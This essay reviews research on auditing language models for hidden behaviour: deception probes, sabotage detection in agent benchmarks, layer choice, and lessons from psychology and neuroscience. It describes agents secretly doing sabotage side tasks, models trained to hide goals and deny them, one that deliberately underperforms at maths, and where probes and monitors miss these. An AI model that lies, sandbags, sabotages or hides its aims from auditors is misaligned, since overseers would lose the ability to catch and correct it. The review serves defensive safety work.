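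Across 2,000 probes trained on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, statements, layers and tokens, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance and the choice of layer for 2.7 per cent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0 and 5.8 per cent.

The small share for layers depends on which layers were compared. Layers 20, 25 and 31 lie between about 48 and 74 per cent of Gemma's depth, where one might expect similar results. Including the first layer would probably have raised the share. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who already plans to read somewhere in the middle of the network should spend more effort on the training instructions than on choosing the exact layer.

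The instructions matter because the kinds of deception differ. A probe trained with generic instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten test datasets, and the best single probe reached 0.721. When the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset from those aimed at specific kinds of deception, the average rose to 0.797. That figure is optimistic, because they chose each probe after seeing its results. In a fairer test, on artificial examples whose kind of deception they knew in advance, the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of 16 kinds.

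On one dataset, in which models were under pressure to lie about facts they knew, the generic probe scored 0.374, which is worse than chance. It tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model was instructed to act as Boeing's spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. It truthfully answered a question about a software fault, and the probe flagged the answer. The probe may have detected that the model was departing from its assigned role.

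This failure probably didn't come from reading the wrong layer. Probes trained on examples from the test data scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. These probes may have learned superficial cues peculiar to each dataset. Even so, their success shows that the activations contained enough information to separate honest answers from deceptive ones, but the generic probe hadn't learned to use it.

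### Probes for sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to overcome this variety with more data. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the assistant says something it has reason to believe is false. In most of them, the transcript itself reveals the falsehood. For example, an assistant might lie in one answer and then, when asked, insist that it was accurate.

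To test the probes on sabotage, the researchers gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They had the probe score the replies "Yes" and "No" for falsehood and calculated

suspicion = score for "No" − score for "Yes"

If the agent has just worked on the side task, "No" is a lie, so the scores might be 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.8. After an honest step, they might be 0.1 and 0.9, a difference of −0.8.

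In October 2026 the team reported an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tests, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. On a larger set, BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The advantage was clearer at a threshold that flags only 1 per cent of honest steps. At that threshold, on the largest Qwen model, the best probe's detection rate for steps after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor built on the model Kimi K3.

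The comparison favours the probes in some ways. The monitors couldn't see the agents' written reasoning, which would often have revealed the side task. Monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI did poorly because the companies' systems blocked many of the requests. The agents had been told to pursue a side task, so the results may not carry over to models that develop harmful aims in training.

Even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per step can be a problem for long tasks. If the alarms were independent, an honest agent that took 100 steps would set off at least one 63 per cent of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a challenge in real use.

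On the three largest models, including Kimi K3, the probes kept improving as the team added training data, up to the full set, although the layers stayed the same. The probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family.

### When the model may not believe it is lying

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes had to tell false denials from true ones. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the models, just above 0.8 on two others, and only 0.63 on the last, which was trained to do badly at maths.

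Reading more layers wasn't enough to solve this. An activation oracle that read all 64 layers scored 0.80 on the same model, yet with a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of honest answers, it caught only 6 per cent of the lies, and the probe caught 5 per cent. But the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the previous turn of the conversation contained a maths question and the model's own bad answer to it. The researchers suggest that without this reminder the model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie.

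Another of the eight models illustrates the same difficulty. When its instructions said the user was a business customer, it recommended renting computer chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied having a goal of promoting it. It behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials to business customers, with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. The probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users, which may have been sincere. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would probably have found nothing, whichever layers the probe read.

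Cooney and colleagues raise a similar concern that many of the models researchers use to evaluate lie detectors may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If a researcher labels a sincere answer as a lie, a probe that correctly classifies it as honest will seem to have failed. Cooney's team found new evidence for this concern, including failures of introspection in Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in AuditBench.

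The hidden-goal results also leave it unclear whether an auditor needs the inner layers. After asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. This simple measure uses only the model's output, and its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. However, the probes caught more of the sabotage by the largest models.

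### How much the choice of layer cost

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the most direct estimate of how much a poor choice of layer lowers a probe's performance. They compared their method with the single-layer probe from *Did you lie?* on seven models with hidden goals, and the median AUROC was 0.94 for their method and 0.75 for the earlier probe. When they trained single-layer probes on their own data, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deeper layers they tried, at 55 to 90 per cent of the models' depth.

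A probe that uses only the best of those layers keeps more than half of the improvement over the earlier probe, while one that uses only the worst keeps none. The team identified the best layer after seeing the results, so an auditor who had to choose a layer in advance would do worse on average.

A range of 0.12 can be consistent with Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer accounts for only a few per cent of the variance, because a share of variance depends on what else varies. Some of their training instructions were so unsuitable that the probes did worse than chance. Next to differences of that size, even a substantial effect of layer would account for a small share.

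Reading several layers usually avoids the problem, but not always. On the model that hid its ability at maths, the probe that read all six layers scored 0.70 in this comparison, while the best single-layer probe scored 0.79. An auditor could not have known in advance which single layer would score best.

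## Does the lesson from psychology carry over to safety audits?

The history of stage models in psychology is a warning for auditors only if four things are true:

- Staged accounts influence where auditors look inside a model, or how they interpret finding nothing.
- Those accounts rest on kinds of inference that misled psychologists.
- Language models have the properties that made those inferences unsafe in people.
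- The resulting mistake would change a conclusion about a model's safety.

There is good evidence that language models have these properties, but much less that staged accounts influence audits.

### Whether auditors depend on staged accounts

In published audits, auditors rarely seem to choose layers based on staged accounts of processing. They could also read every layer, since the model computes all its activations anyway. In Llama 3.3 70B, the residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide, so saving it after each of the 80 layers at two bytes per number takes about 1.3 megabytes per token.

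Reading every layer also gives an auditor more chances to find something that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a copy of BERT with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, even though it can't have learned anything about sentiment.

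An auditor who runs a separate probe on each of 80 layers, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would get at least one false alarm on an honest model 55 per cent of the time if the errors were independent. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring layers contain similar information. A single classifier that reads many layers together avoids most of the problem, so scanning everything is a good answer to the worry about stages when the auditor is reading activations. It works less well for ablation, because a large model has too many combinations of components to try removing each one, so the auditor needs some theory of which components belong together.

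An auditor might also find the layer where known lies are easiest to detect, then see no sign of lying at that layer in a new model. Treating this as a clean result assumes that an unknown lie would show up in the same place. This is the claim of generality, and auditors can rely on it without believing in stages.

### Whether better access makes the inferences safe

Psychologists inferred completed stages from additive reaction times, and separate components from what brain-damaged patients could no longer do. Some accounts of transformers make similar inferences. Davies and Khakzar point out that the pipeline account of BERT, for example, relied on probe accuracy. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that researchers who study human language have overemphasized a comparable sequence, from sounds to grammar to meaning, when much of the evidence pointed to more unified processing.

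Hu, Jiang and colleagues describe a case where research on neural networks repeated a mistake from neuroscience. Neuroscientists had hoped to explain how the brain represents objects with single cells that respond to them, and later turned to patterns across many cells. Researchers studying image-recognition networks then found single units that responded to objects, and only afterwards discovered that these responses were a poor guide to which units mattered.

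However, network researchers can check their inferences in ways that psychologists never could. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a network researcher, lists the advantages. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise. They know the strength of every connection, can remove or edit any part, and can all study the same network. They can therefore compare a model before and after an edit, whereas a neuropsychologist has to compare a patient with other people.

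Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether such access is enough. They took a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console, with a complete map of its 3,510 transistors, and removed the transistors one at a time to see whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, but a naive researcher might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

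This comparison is a little unfair to language models. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's program, not the chip, so no transistor could have been specific to the game. A language model's weights contain what it has learned, and some of its components may be specific to one behaviour. Jonas and Kording also think that removing transistors would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Language model researchers can get closer to isolating a single operation by using pairs of prompts that differ in one word.

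Still, the chip shows that exact interventions can lead to a wrong conclusion. Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly argue that a decade of major advances in brain recording has not produced a theory that links computation to intelligent behaviour. A researcher with full access can still make a bad inference, but can also find out that it was bad. Psychologists argued for decades over whether a patient's surviving abilities reflected the normal working of the undamaged parts, whereas researchers studying GPT-2 small could measure how the backup heads changed.

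### Redundant and localised functions

Self-repair is the clearest evidence that language models share the properties that caused trouble in psychology. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it overdetermination when several pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Incompatible explanations can then fit the same data, so the researcher has to run a different kind of experiment.

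Removing a part can also make it look more important than it is. Hu, Jiang and colleagues describe experiments in which suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately impaired its singing, but birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits that could support singing without the region once they had adjusted. A language model's weights don't adjust after an ablation, so researchers see only the equivalent of sudden silencing. To see the equivalent of recovery, they would have to train the damaged model further.

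But some functions in language models depend heavily on just a few attention heads or neurons. If hidden aims work the same way, removing the right component would be an informative test.

Localisation makes a partial search riskier, though. An auditor who reads only the middle layers of a network has a good chance of noticing a behaviour that leaves traces in every layer, but may miss one that depends on two attention heads near the end. An auditor who doesn't know how a hidden behaviour works therefore has to allow for both redundancy, which mainly makes conclusions from ablation less reliable, and localisation, which mainly does the same to conclusions from reading a few layers.

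### How a missed layer changes a clean result

Some invented numbers can show how much a wrong assumption about layers might matter. Suppose 10 per cent of models like the one under audit have a hidden behaviour, and the auditor's probe catches 90 per cent of these without ever raising a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the behaviour, and the probe misses 10 of them. It also finds nothing in the 900 harmless models. After a clean result, the probability that the model has the behaviour is

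10 / (10 + 900) = 1.1 per cent

Now suppose that only 60 per cent of such behaviours are in the layers the auditor reads. The probe can then catch 90 per cent of 60, which is 54, and misses the other 46. The probability after a clean result is

46 / (46 + 900) = 4.9 per cent

An auditor who reports the lower figure when the higher one is correct understates the risk by a factor of more than four. A company that releases models only when the probability is below 2 per cent would then release a model it should have held back, while a company with a 5 per cent limit would release the model either way.

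A better probe would hardly help, because even one that caught every behaviour in those layers would leave a probability of 40 / 940, or 4.3 per cent. To get the probability below 2 per cent with the original probe, the auditor would have to read layers that contain at least 91 per cent of such behaviours.

Nobody knows the true percentage for real hidden behaviours. It could be well above 60, because transformers, unlike brains, have a residual stream, which often lets a probe at layer 40 pick up what layer 15 computed. The same arithmetic applies to prompts, and the choice of prompts may be the bigger problem. If only 60 per cent of hidden behaviours appear in response to the auditor's prompts, a clean result leaves the same 4.9 per cent, however many layers the auditor reads.

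Despite its errors, a coarse account of the layers can also help an auditor decide where to start looking, as long as the auditor doesn't also use it to conclude that the unread layers are safe. In the example, the weaker audit still cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 4.9. If the auditor adds a behavioural test that independently catches half of all hidden behaviours, 23 of the 46 remain, and the risk falls to 2.5 per cent.

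### Proposals to borrow from the study of minds

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that many studies of language models identify a component that affects a behaviour without establishing what the component does. They cite work on factual knowledge in which researchers located a fact in the middle layers but could not reliably edit it there. They propose describing the model's task, the steps that solve it, the basic operations behind those steps and the parts that carry them out, and making these descriptions consistent with one another.

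Vilas and colleagues accept explanations that propose a sequence of steps. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they understood those circuits better only after proposing what steps they might perform. Researchers must then put the proposal to what the paper calls a severe test, one that would probably expose it if it were wrong. Vilas and colleagues acknowledge that the safety benefits of this research are still speculative and consider other work on AI more urgent.

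Hu, Jiang and colleagues want researchers to establish separately whether a model uses some information, what a component does with it, and how components depend on one another. They would also treat the choice of unit, whether a neuron, an attention head or something larger, as a hypothesis. By that standard, an auditor shouldn't assume that a layer is the right unit just because software makes layers easy to examine.

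Other researchers are more interested in the methods cognitive science already has. Ku and colleagues note that the algorithms a language model learns aren't obviously located in any particular place, and recommend methods that don't require locating them. For example, an auditor who knows only that a model was trained to predict text could expect it to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 per cent if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

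Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, argue that a trustworthy explanation has to predict a system's behaviour and show where to intervene to change it. One strategy they recommend is dividing a complex ability into simpler ones, which is how psychologists arrived at many of the boxes in their models. They also require the explanation to fit the system's internal structure. This offers some protection against wrong explanations, but redundant parts can make a wrong explanation appear to fit.

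A few researchers have borrowed from the study of brain damage. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) adapts clinical tests for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, to models that handle only text. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes using data from stroke patients to identify which of a model's computations are essential. These data may help with language, although they depend on the same doubtful assumption that surviving parts work as before. They can't help much with hidden aims, because no patients have lost anything comparable. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) instead uses what a model is known to lack to predict which human errors it will share. That is more useful to psychologists than to auditors, who often don't know what a model lacks.

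### Doubts about mechanistic explanation itself

Some critics think the search for mechanisms inside language models is a mistake. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, compares it to forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the air. An advanced model's weights can take up terabytes, and the commentary argues that nobody is likely to compress the model's behaviour into an explanation short enough to understand. Any such summary would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The commentary recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, partly because models often keep working when researchers remove whole layers.

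Rare cases are a serious problem for staged accounts, which mostly describe averages. The argument about compression is weaker, because an auditor who asks whether a model has a particular hidden aim doesn't need to explain everything else it does. The recommended alternative also has a familiar weakness, because a pattern that researchers can read across many neurons may not be one the model uses. They can test this by changing the pattern, but then they are studying mechanisms again, in larger units. The recent success of probes at detecting sabotage supports reading broad patterns more than it supports tracing mechanisms.

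In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) takes a more moderate view. He once believed that only interpretability could realistically provide highly reliable safeguards, but now expects neither it nor behavioural testing to be highly reliable against superintelligent systems. One reason is that it is very hard to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception, since auditors may have missed it. He still wants them to use interpretability alongside other methods, because methods with different weaknesses are less likely to miss the same things. A commenter on the post who has experience in neuroscience argues that easier experiments don't remove the basic problems, and that interpretability has more to learn from neuroscience's failures than from its successes.

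In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which they can measure progress. An auditor who takes this approach has less need to describe the model's computation as a series of stages, but still has to know how often the chosen method misses things.

### Checks and what they cost

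**State rival explanations in advance.** Roberts and Sternberg's tests of reaction times were informative because the stage model and its rivals predicted different results. Auditors can do the same. Suppose a model writes faulty code for one company's customers, and the auditor suspects that layers 20–30 or layers 45–55 identify the company. The auditor can remove what either group of layers writes about the company and see whether the sabotage continues:

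| Information removed from | If only 20–30 identify the company | If only 45–55 do | If either group is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 20–30 | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Layers 45–55 | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Both | Stops | Stops | Stops |

If an auditor tests only layers 20–30 and the sabotage continues, it would be premature to conclude that those layers aren't involved, for the reason shown in the last column.

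Writing down predictions takes little besides time, but it suits only the later part of an audit, when the auditor has something specific to test. One rival explanation should be that the method would find the same thing in a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several such comparisons need no more than one run of the model. If the real model beats each of 20 randomised versions, the result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, because it would happen by luck only 1 time in 21.

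An auditor who tests 80 layers separately needs 1,599 randomised versions rather than 20, because the auditor has to divide the 5 per cent threshold by 80. Twenty are enough if the auditor instead compares the real model's best layer with the best layer of each randomised version.

**Auditors can remove components together.** Neuroscientists did this to study how mice prepare a movement. Hu, Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which silencing the relevant area on one side of the brain disturbed its activity, which quickly recovered. When the experimenters silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover in time. Each side could apparently restore the other, which the experimenters couldn't have learned by silencing only one.

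The cost depends on how many combinations the auditor tries. Llama 3.3 70B has 5,120 attention heads. If one run through a set of test prompts takes 30 seconds, an invented figure, the costs are:

| What the auditor removes | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer | 80 | 40 minutes |
| Every pair of layers | 3,160 | 26 hours |
| Every group of three layers | 82,160 | 29 days |
| Each head, with and without a known set | About 10,240 | 3.6 days |
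| Every pair of heads | 13.1 million | 12.5 years |

The fourth row is conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues' method for finding backup heads. It is practical because it starts from components the auditor already suspects, so it can't find a backup for a mechanism nobody has noticed. The auditor also needs to rule out general damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) does this by comparing each targeted removal with a random one, which adds at least one run per test.

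Auditors should look at results for individual prompts. People seem to read the same word differently depending on what else is on the list, and an average would hide this. Similarly, suppose removing a component changes a model's score by 5 on 1 per cent of prompts and not at all on the rest. The average change is 0.05, which an auditor could easily dismiss. The auditor needs about 300 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected prompt.

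Reporting a separate result for each prompt takes no extra computing, because the model processes each prompt anyway. But a result from one prompt is noisy. If rewording a prompt typically shifts the effect by 1, averaging over 25 versions of each prompt reduces the uncertainty to about 0.2 and turns 300 prompts into 7,500. Someone also has to examine the unusual cases.

Vilas and colleagues recommend trying a method on systems whose design is known. AuditBench does something similar with models trained to have hidden behaviours. Auditors can use such models to estimate how often their whole procedure misses a hidden behaviour, instead of assuming that they know the right layers to examine.

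This is probably the most expensive check, because someone has to train the models, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. If an audit catches 18 of 20 planted behaviours, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 68 per cent. With the same 10 per cent starting probability, a clean result would then leave a risk of 3.4 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent. These figures also assume that planted behaviours are as easy to find as ones that arise naturally.
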